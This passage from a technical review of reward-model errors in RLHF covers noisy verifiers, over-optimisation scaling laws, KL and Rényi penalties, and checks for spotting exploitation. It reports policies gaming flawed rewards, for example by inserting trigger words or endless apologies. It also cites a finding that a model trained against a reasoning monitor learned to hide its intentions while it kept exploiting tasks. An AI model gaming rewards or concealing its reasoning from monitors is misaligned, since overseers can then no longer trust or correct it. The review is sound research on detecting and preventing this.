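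*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an extreme case. It trains recommendation models on the averaged choices of several people. If only one of 40 people chose an item, a list containing it can get the same advantage as a list containing an item that all 40 chose. One run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps, when its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. But another run with a control on length trained well, and the division improved its results, so the harm from amplification doesn't always outweigh the division's benefits.

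### Training on deliberately faulty checkers

Several 2026 studies measured the effect of noise by corrupting the results of an automatic check, which lets researchers evaluate the final policy against the correct results. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on short Python problems. Each time a prompt came up, there was a fixed probability that they would reverse every unit test result for all of the policy's responses to it.

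Late in training, the average reward on held-out problems was within 1 percentage point of clean training at every noise rate tested up to 20%, and about 2 points below it at 30%. At 40%, the reward fell substantially. These figures are imprecise because there were only 90 held-out problems and three to six runs per setting. The 95% interval at 20% noise runs from 2.9 points worse than clean training to 1.8 points better.

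This is a mild kind of noise. Reversing a whole group of pass/fail rewards turns every advantage $A$ into $-A$. If that happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A - pA = (1-2p)A$$

At 20% noise, the average update is therefore 60% as large as in clean training and points in the same direction, apart from the effects of limits on update size. Reversing individual responses did more damage than reversing whole groups. At 10% noise, the final reward fell from 0.884 to 0.863 with individual reversals and to 0.883 with group reversals, though each setting had only a few runs. Plesner and colleagues left a penalty for badly formatted answers uncorrupted, so even the noisiest runs had some correct feedback.

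Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when random errors stop learning altogether. Let $J$ be the share of correct answers that a checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. For a prompt that the policy answers wrongly with probability $p$, their simplest model gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Wrong answers become rarer if $J$ is positive and more common if it is negative. Rad and colleagues tested this on about 10,000 Python problems with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which solved about 12.8% of held-out problems before training.

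| $J$ | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The equation may also explain why accepting wrong answers was worse than rejecting correct ones at the same $J$. On a prompt that the policy answers correctly 13% of the time, a checker whose only error is rejecting correct answers gives few positive rewards. The standard deviation of its rewards is about 0.19, compared with 0.44 for a checker whose only error is accepting wrong answers. Dividing by the smaller standard deviation makes initial learning more than twice as fast.

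Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive $J$ changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. The experiment doesn't establish this, because every run stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisier ones still behind. Their analysis shows that under a KL penalty the policy settles at a point that depends on $J$, in which case more training would not close the gap.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

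The noise described so far doesn't depend on what the response contains. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested errors that do, using decimal arithmetic problems. When their checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, the policy learned to use another and eventually did about as well as with a clean checker. When the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, progress stopped early. By about step 50 the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so the responses to a prompt almost all got the same reward and the policy had little left to learn from.

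In one experiment, any answer that contained a chosen word was accepted. When the word was "Certainly", the policy put it at the start of mostly correct working, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. When the word was "python", the policy began writing code-like text with made-up outputs, and accuracy collapsed to 0.6%. These figures are from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies.

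The checker's error rate before training doesn't predict these results. In one comparison by Egashira and colleagues, accepting errors on only one side of the right answer led to collapse, while accepting them on both sides only held back progress, even though its error rate was strictly higher. The outcome depends on how often the policy already produces the trigger, how much reward it gains from it, and whether the habit that comes with the trigger interferes with solving the problem.

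Gupta and Joshi use this distinction to reconcile results that seem to conflict. In one study they cover, a Qwen2.5 model scored 72.0% on a maths benchmark after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, against 75.9% with clean rewards. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) concludes that noise is much more harmful, but its noise consists of wrong reference answers produced by a model, so training rewards the same wrong answer every time a question is used. Training on only these labels made the policy less likely to find a correct answer in several attempts than it was before training, and worked less well than rewarding the answer format alone.

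Some evidence doesn't fit the theory of random noise. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4. In another study, a Qwen2.5 maths model gained 21.4 points from completely random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Improvement under noisy rewards is therefore weak evidence that the rewards were informative. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

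### Why this leaves learned reward models unsettled

Most of the reassuring results are for noise that is redrawn or that ignores the response's style. A reward model's errors are fixed and depend on the text, so they are more like the "python" trigger than a coin toss. Plesner and colleagues say their controlled experiments don't cover lasting blind spots.

A pass/fail check also limits how much reward a single error can give. If it accepts 20% of wrong answers at random, a wrong answer scores 0.2 on average and a correct one still scores more. A reward model can score a flawed response above every good one, and training then favours the flaw. Reward models also have no fixed counterpart of $J$, because their scores can track quality well on the starting policy's responses but become inversely related to it on the responses that training moves towards.

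In the experiment closest to using a learned reward, Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted their results. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the policy's held-out reward peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, even as the judge's scores for the policy rose. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct tests. Each judge was used in only one run, and predicting test results is a task with a definite answer, so the experiment doesn't show how good a judge of open-ended writing would need to be.

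### Scores that are too close together

As mentioned earlier, training can also be slow because a reward model gives the policy's responses nearly equal scores. Razin and colleagues proved that the time a policy takes to improve by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average score spread}\big)^{-1/3}$$

with the spread measured as a variance on the starting policy's responses. If the spread is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. Accuracy doesn't shorten it, because accuracy depends on the order of the scores and the policy gradient depends on the gaps between them. When those gaps are tiny, the gradient starts small and can't grow quickly.

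They tested this on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, using the public reward model ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five reward models and made a sixth by squeezing the gold scores closer together without changing their order. After the scores were adjusted to a common scale, the squeezed model had a spread of 0.11 and perfect accuracy. The five trained models had spreads from 0.31 to 0.63 and correctly ordered 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs.

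The policy's gold reward rose more slowly with the squeezed model than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the trained reward models raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward directly, which had a spread of 0.26. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the trained models than under the gold reward, and could fall. Across these few rewards, the gain in gold reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with score spread, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of spread and accuracy.

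Noise adds to the spread of scores, so a large spread isn't good in itself. In the best-of-64 example, a noise variance of 3 quadruples the spread and halves the true gain. Razin and colleagues saw something similar with public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B gave the largest spread for every policy they tried and produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was inaccurate, so the gold reward didn't rise to match.

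GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation. If a reward model's scores are the true rewards multiplied by 0.01, the division undoes the scaling exactly and the small spread does no harm. If the scores also contain noise that didn't shrink, the division enlarges that noise too. Before deciding whether to rescale a small score spread, a developer therefore needs to know how much of it would remain if the reward model were retrained.

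### Errors that do little harm, and some that help

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, by Shang, Strauss and colleagues, sorts reward errors by their effect on training. In its simplest model, where learning about one response doesn't affect the others directly, each response has a number called a logit that determines its probability. The logit changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \text{average score}\big)$$

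A response that scores below the policy's average becomes less likely whether its score is slightly or far too low. Errors in these responses' scores are usually harmless unless they make the best response less likely. An error also has little effect if the response's probability, $\pi(y)$, is close to zero.

The factor $\pi(y)$ can also make correct scores unhelpful. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The mediocre response's logit rises at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372, and the best one's at 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.0144, about 26 times slower. Soon the policy writes the mediocre response nearly every time. The average is then close to 0.8, and the best response has become so rare that the policy takes a very long time to switch to it. Wrongly scoring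 the mediocre response at −1 would prevent this delay.

By the same reasoning, a bad but common response can stall training if the reward model rates it as mediocre. Shang and colleagues saw this in practice when they trained a small Qwen3 model to follow two formatting instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only responses that followed both instructions could teach it both.

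The proofs assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a very simple policy, so Shang and colleagues also tested whether the theory helps choose a reward model. They changed the accuracy measure to ignore a wrong ordering when all the worse responses score below the policy's average. Across 13 reward models and four policies, the modified measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did. The correlation was still below 0.4, and it was negative in some settings.

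### Why errors among the top scores count most

Overrating a response adds little to its probability if it still scores below average, but the same error at the top of the range can change what the policy mostly writes. With $\beta = 0.5$, raising a score from −3 to −2 increases the response's weight in the exact solution from 0.002 to 0.018, while raising one from 2 to 3 increases it from 55 to 403.

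The penalty coefficient $\beta$ determines the range of scores where the reward model's accuracy matters most. If the starting policy's scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the exact solution to the penalised objective has mean $1/\beta$ and the same variance. At $\beta = 0.5$, the new mean is 2. About 2.3% of the starting policy's responses score above 2, compared with half of the new policy's. A reward model could therefore be accurate on the other 97.7% of the starting policy's responses and still give bad results.

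In the mixture of familiar and unfamiliar responses, those scoring above 3 have an average true reward of 1.9, and about a fifth of them are in the unfamiliar style. The average falls to 0.2 for responses scoring above 4 and to −0.9 for those above 5. Higher scores indicate better responses over most of the range but worse ones at the very top, where a strongly optimised policy's responses end up.

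*Chasing the Tail* (2025) proves that reward errors on the best responses dominate the trade-off between quality and KL divergence. In its simulations, a reward that was inaccurate only on those responses gave acceptable win rates at a small KL divergence, but the win rate collapsed as the divergence grew. A short trial run might therefore not reveal the problem.

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) studies a small neural network learning a reward that depends on one hidden direction in its input. Each training example is weighted by $e^{y/\beta}$, where $y$ is its noisy reward label, so the network fits high-reward examples most closely. Lowering $\beta$ brings the ideal policy closer to the best responses, but it also concentrates the fit on fewer examples and makes the reward harder to learn. Only a limited range of $\beta$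 keeps the ideal policy close enough to the best responses and the reward easy enough to learn. When the weights come from an imperfect reward model instead of the labels, its errors make the reward harder to learn and narrow that range. The analysis uses direct reward labels and normally distributed inputs, so it doesn't establish which $\beta$ to choose for a language model.

Shang and colleagues prove that rare errors do little harm, but only up to a chosen training time. The error's initial probability must also be below a threshold that shrinks exponentially as that time grows. A flawed style that initially makes up one response in a thousand may have no visible effect in a short run but account for most responses by the end of a long one.

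## Deciding how far to optimise against a reward model

A policy reaches a reward model's worst errors only if training moves it far enough, so developers have to decide when to stop. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure carefully what happens as optimisation continues. They needed more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. For each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they marked the one this model scored higher as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

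With both methods the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. In one best-of-n example the prompt was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of only −0.34. Scores for single prompts don't follow the average curve closely. Here, the best of 30,000 was a description of a pothole, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's, which makes the gold model's scores for riddles doubtful.

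### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues related the average gold reward to $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, they calculated this divergence as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. They found a different curve for each method, with coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that depend on the reward model. (This $\beta$ is not the coefficient of the KL penalty.) Each curve peaks where its slope is zero.

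| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold reward | $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ | $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ |
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha / 2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gain at the peak | $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$ | $\beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |

If $x$ is the distance as a fraction of the peak distance, the gain as a fraction of the peak gain is $x(2-x)$ for best-of-n and $x(1-\log x)$ for reinforcement learning. The coefficients cancel out, so for a given method, stopping at the same $x$, early or late, loses the same fraction of the peak gain with every reward model that follows these curves.

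| KL divergence relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain, best-of-n | Share of the peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Stopping early keeps most of the gain. If best-of-n performance peaks at a KL divergence of 6 nats, which takes about 1,100 responses, then 11 responses already give three quarters of the peak gain.

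Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data on up to 1,000 responses, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 responses, or 10 nats. The reinforcement learning curve is less reliable because its slope is infinite at zero distance, so it can't be right for very small distances.

The peak in reinforcement learning is also hard to predict from early data. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and about the same $\alpha$. The peak comes at 55 nats if $\alpha/\beta$ is 3 and at 148 nats if it is 3.5, so a modest error in fitting the early part of the curve can move the estimated peak a long way.

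KL divergence isn't a good way to compare how far best-of-n and reinforcement learning have optimised, because reinforcement learning needs far more of it for the same gain in reward. Best-of-n chooses among responses from the unchanged starting policy, while each step of reinforcement learning changes the policy produced by the previous step. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold reward.

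Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Both performed best at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy didn't over-optimise sooner. It gained less from optimisation because it performed better to begin with. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

### New comparisons and repeated passes

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size in the study barely improved on guessing. Above that, more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation.

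To check whether the small datasets gave too few training steps, Gao and colleagues ran several passes over the same comparisons. A model that guesses has a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655. After optimisation, the extra passes made no difference to the gold reward, but four times as much data raised it substantially.

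The 2,000-comparison figure probably doesn't carry over to current models. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models, and they note that some of OpenAI's other results contradicted their finding that larger reward models need about as many comparisons as small ones to start learning. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 reward model on 3,000 pairs, and it reached about 80% accuracy. Their pairs were relatively easy, because they kept only those that their gold reward clearly separated.

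Wang and colleagues also measured what share of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward, with both rewards on a common scale. When they kept the best of 64 responses, this share averaged 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 pairs, 25% for 20,000 pairs and 17% for 80,000 pairs.

### Noise and out-of-distribution failure

Ordinary noise in the scores makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward, as in the earlier best-of-64 example, but doesn't make it fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the gap between $\alpha$ and the slope of the proxy reward to this noise. They attribute the eventual decline, which comes from the $\beta$ term, mostly to out-of-distribution failure, and give the example of a learned reward for length, like the one described earlier.

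This split requires the noise to be independent of quality and either normally distributed or small. The earlier mixture of familiar and unfamiliar styles didn't meet that condition, and its true reward fell even though the errors averaged zero. A falling gold reward therefore shows that the policy has reached responses the reward model scores inaccurately, but not whether retrained reward models would make the same errors.

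The curve also gives a rough estimate of what fresh labels are worth. Suppose a developer divides the distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model on new comparisons before each one. Adding up the gains from $k$ rounds of length $d/k$ gives

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta \log k)$$

The extra gain is $\beta d \log k$. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times as much gain as one. This estimate is surely optimistic, because it assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The formula must also fail for very short rounds. The $\alpha$ term doesn't change, so relabelling leaves the loss from ordinary noise unchanged.

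### How much gain a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how the coefficients depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. A fraction $p$ of all responses would make sense as answers to any given prompt. The developer has $M$ comparisons, chosen without knowing the rewards, and the policy may move at most $K$ nats from a starting policy that ignores reward. The average gain in gold reward is then at most

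$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Rewards for responses from the starting policy are normally distributed around the mean with standard deviation $\sigma$. A standard inequality relating averages under two distributions then limits the gain from a KL budget of $K$ to $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for any positive $t$. This limit is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives the KL term in the minimum, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

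$M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and on average at most $2pM$ of those suit the current prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so the policy can't do better than pick the best of the suitable labelled ones. The largest of $N$ normal draws averages at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula covers prompts that no labelled response suits.

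If $p = 0.001$, 300,000 comparisons include about 600 labelled responses that suit each prompt. This supports a budget of $\log 601$, or 6.4 nats, and a gain of at most 3.6 standard deviations. With 3 million comparisons, the budget rises to 8.7 nats and the maximum gain to 4.2 standard deviations, about 17% higher. Doubling the original maximum gain would take about 65 trillion comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a good choice of comparisons can come fairly close to the upper bound. They compare every pair among $\sqrt{2M}$ responses to get a complete ranking. The policy then picks the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. This achieves $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$, which is about half the upper bound of $\log(1+2pM)$ when $M$ is very large. The growth rate is the same when the labels are noisy. But the proof requires $p\sqrt{2M}$ to be at least 4, which takes 8 million comparisons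 when $p$ is 0.001. The worked case doesn't meet this condition, so its 6.4 nats are only an upper bound.

The assumption that rewards are independent is also a strong one, because it means a comparison gives no information about similar responses. A real reward model can learn from a few hundred comparisons that, for example, invented citations are bad everywhere. The theoretical model can represent this kind of generalisation only through $p$.

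To test the growth rate, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached. They also tried reweighting the responses using the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective. For each of ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and method, they fitted a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ to the results from ten reward models, with an $R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.99.

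The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. For the smallest proxy with clean labels and best-of-n, those fits had an $R^2$ of 0.57 and 0.80, compared with 0.992 for $\sqrt{\log M}$ and 0.990 for $\log M$. The experiment barely separates the last two. $\log M$ fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, while $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted better for the two larger proxies with clean labels, by a small but statistically significant margin.

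Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The gains may come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons. The fits also model the height of the peak with two free constants, so they don't test the value of $p$ or whether the peak comes at $\log(1+2pM)$ nats.

### A stopping rule

The bound suggests a first check for best-of-n. A developer would use up the worked case's budget of 6.4 nats by sampling about 1,600 responses. Beyond that, the reward model contains no more information from the comparisons to exploit. The bound doesn't predict a decline past this point, because it assumes a proxy that makes the best possible use of the labels. Optimising against a real reward model can start doing harm much earlier.

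A limit of 6.4 nats is of little use for reinforcement learning, which produces less improvement per nat of KL divergence than best-of-n sampling. Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs reached at least 64 nats, compared with 4.5 nats for choosing the best of 256 responses, so a policy trained with reinforcement learning might still be improving well past 6.4 nats.

Measuring the peak directly is more reliable:

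1. Run a pilot with a weak KL penalty or none, and save checkpoints at increasing KL divergence.
2. Have people compare each checkpoint's responses with the starting policy's, on prompts that played no part in training.
3. Fit the curve for the optimisation method in use and estimate the peak.
4. Stop the full run at about half the KL divergence of the estimated peak.
5. Repeat the pilot after changing the reward model, its training data or the optimisation method.

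Stopping at half the peak's KL divergence loses 5% to 9% of the maximum gain but leaves room for error in estimating the peak. If that estimate is four times too high, the run stops at twice the true peak's KL divergence and still achieves 83% of the maximum gain for best-of-n or 92% for reinforcement learning.

A developer can also stop training at a chosen proxy score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how to choose this score for constrained PPO. The developer first trains several policies without a KL penalty, plots each one's proxy scores against scores from a gold model, and finds the proxy score where over-optimisation begins. The developer then trains the final policy until it reaches the lowest of these scores.

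Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, argue that under best-of-n the average true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, provided that true quality has at most one turning point as the proxy score increases. A simple search can then find the best n. If true quality rises and falls several times, the average true reward can have several peaks. Their search algorithm, HedgeTune, needs true-reward scores for a sample of responses.

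Practitioners usually lack those scores. The experiments use a gold model that can score any number of responses, but a developer who had such a model would train on it. People can compare responses instead, but telling a 60% win rate from a 57% one takes about 2,100 comparisons at each of the two checkpoints, so testing several checkpoints costs as much as labelling a small preference dataset. A stronger reward model or a language model judge is cheaper, but it may share the proxy's errors and make the peak appear later than it is.

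Nobody knows $p$ either. Overestimating it tenfold raises the calculated budget by about 2.3 nats, as much as collecting ten times as many comparisons.

### The KL penalty as a safeguard

Most developers rely on a KL penalty instead of measuring the peak. Gao and colleagues tested several penalty strengths and found that a stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward. In their experiments it therefore worked like early stopping, although they warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

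*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that a policy trained against an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because the unpenalised policy may have trained past its peak, and an earlier checkpoint might have matched the penalised one. Only a comparison at equal KL divergence can show whether a penalty does more than early stopping would.

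A penalty can turn the decline into a plateau. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, with a penalty coefficient of 0.005, the gold reward mostly levelled off and ended at most 0.1 standard deviations below its peak, even though 41% to 66% of the final gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. In one run, the gold reward peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat while the proxy reward kept rising. By contrast, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes harm to true quality at high KL budgets as inevitable.

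Single runs with other coefficients fit this explanation. With a coefficient of 0.001, the gold reward fell by 0.067 from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 for coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05. The policies and proxies had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the gold reward was the average of two learned models, which could have missed some of the damage. A developer still has to choose the coefficient, and a coefficient that lets the policy settle beyond the gold reward's peak gives little protection.

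### Rare responses with extreme scores

The KL penalty has a more basic weakness if a few responses can earn enormous scores. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the starting policy arbitrarily close to zero. This policy produces almost exactly what the starting policy would, except for a tiny share of responses with huge scores.

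Suppose the chance that a response scores above $t$ is $1/t^3$. The table compares two ways of adding at least 10 to the average score. Its last row uses the Rényi divergence of order 2, another measure of the distance between policies.

| | Favour scores above 1,000 | Favour scores above 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Original probability | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-18}$ |
| New probability | 1% | 0.001% |
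| KL divergence | 0.15 nats | 0.0003 nats |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 11.5 nats | 18.4 nats |

The more extreme the scores, the smaller the KL penalty the policy incurs. If the scores followed a standard normal distribution instead, giving 1% probability to scores above 1,000 would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues' reassuring result about selection with light-tailed, independent errors also holds as the KL penalty weakens, provided true quality is light-tailed too.

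The evidence on whether real reward models have such tails is mixed. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that the Starling 7B reward model would score very highly. If a policy wrote the best one they found 1% of the time, its KL divergence from the Llama chat model would be 13 nats, but its average score would rise by only about 0.02. They couldn't search every possibility, though, and a later attack, TOMPA, found nonsensical sequences that reward models scored abnormally high.

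Light-tailed errors don't make a reward model safe either. Gao and colleagues observed over-optimisation, which errors can't produce if they are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, so the responses a reward model overrates most also tend to be bad.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, deliberately created heavy tails by raising a small reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping the original sign. At the 8th power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. The order of the responses doesn't change, so an accuracy test would give the same result. With a KL penalty, the gold reward from a stronger model rose and then collapsed, whereas with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10 it typically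 rose and levelled off.

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much more likely each response has become. The Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio itself before taking the logarithm, so it heavily penalises a huge increase in the probability of one rare response. The Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence, and Zhang and colleagues used the same coefficient for both, so some of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty. Limiting the range of the scores also prevents the heavy-tailed failure, though it can hide real differences between very good responses.

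### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Policies trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) can over-optimise too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths each. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

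For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a weak penalty, models often did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO. Penalising length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but didn't prevent the decline.

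Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the square root of KL divergence, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. This is the form of their best-of-n curve. The choice between the two affects predictions of how much gain is lost by training too long. At four times the peak's KL divergence, 61% of the peak gain remains under the reinforcement learning curve, and none remains under the quadratic in $d$.

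Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss depending only on the relative probabilities of responses in the dataset, which leaves the probabilities of other responses undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A and B start out equally likely, and the dataset contains one label preferring A to B and one preferring B to A. Any policy that keeps A and B equally likely minimises the loss. It could give each of them 45% and the third response 10%, or give each of them 5% and the third response 90%, even though no label compares the third response with another. In a small simulation, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while the probability of the labelled responses fell.

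Training statistics were a poor guide to when to stop. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy on comparisons was closely related to the win rate. For IPO, accuracy and win rate were related only because larger models did better on both. A developer using these methods therefore needs to save several checkpoints during the first pass through the data and have people or an independent judge compare their responses.

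## Recognising that a policy is exploiting reward model errors

A reward model's score can rise because the policy is writing better responses or because it has found something that the reward model overrates. Developers need evidence besides the score to tell which is happening. A simple way to collect it is to set aside a few hundred prompts before training, save the starting policy's responses to them, and sample new responses at every checkpoint.

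### Checks to run during training

| Check | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent ratings | The proxy score rises while people or a separate judge rate the responses lower | Flaws that the raters also like, and a failure that spreads while average quality improves |
| Style counts | Length, lists or stock phrases move far outside their range in the labelled responses | Habits that nobody thought to count |
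| Agreement between retrained reward models | Their rankings of the policy's responses become less alike | Flaws that all the models share |
| Similarity among top-scoring responses | High-scoring replies to different prompts become nearly identical | Exploits that take many forms, such as confident false claims |
| Paraphrasing | Scores drop when a rewording keeps the meaning | Errors about content |
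| Internal outliers | The network represents more and more responses unlike the starting policy's | Flaws that the representation barely encodes |

Only the independent ratings measure quality directly. The other checks show that something has changed, so someone has to read the responses to decide whether the change is bad. Reading a sample of the highest-scoring responses as well as a random sample helps. Suppose a stock opening appears in 20 of 1,000 responses, including 15 of the 50 highest-scoring. A random sample of 50 would contain it once on average, compared with 15 times in the top 50.

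Style features are easy to count, but someone has to choose which ones. Counting every phrase avoids that choice but produces false alarms. If a single phrase goes from 10 to 30 appearances in 1,000 responses, chance is an unlikely explanation. Among 10,000 phrases of similar frequency, though, about seven would rise that much by chance, so a second sample of responses is needed to confirm the finding.

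Many developers also watch the KL divergence from the starting policy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that this number combines all changes, good and bad, and that a policy can adopt a flattering tone with very little increase in KL divergence. The survey also describes another signal, a sharp drop in the total size of the activations in the policy's final layer. The researchers who found this signal think the drop means that the policy has begun to ignore the prompt in favour of a template. Measuring it takes little extra compute because the policy produces these activations anyway.

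*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model with a compressed internal representation, then measures how far each new response lies from the starting policy's responses in that representation. It counts a response as an outlier if this distance exceeds a threshold that about 1% of ordinary responses should cross. The share of outliers is the warning signal, and it rose as exploitation appeared. A response can also be an outlier because it is much better than anything the starting policy wrote, so a high share is a reason to read the outliers before stopping the run.

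None of these checks should become part of the reward. The survey describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning and caught it exploiting coding tasks. When the researchers included the monitor in training, the model could learn to keep its intentions out of its reasoning and still exploit the tasks.

### A policy that learned to apologise

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned to exploit this and kept apologising until training collapsed. This is a single example, but it would have been easy to catch by counting apologies, because the count would have risen long before the collapse.

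Huang and colleagues also looked for signs of exploitation inside the policy. For each of 100 prompts, they sorted the policy's responses by hand into eight that exploited the reward model and eight normal ones. They compared the responses using the average of the final-layer activations in Llama 3 8B. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.67 between two exploiting responses, 0.75 between two normal ones, and 0.45 between an exploiting response and a normal one.

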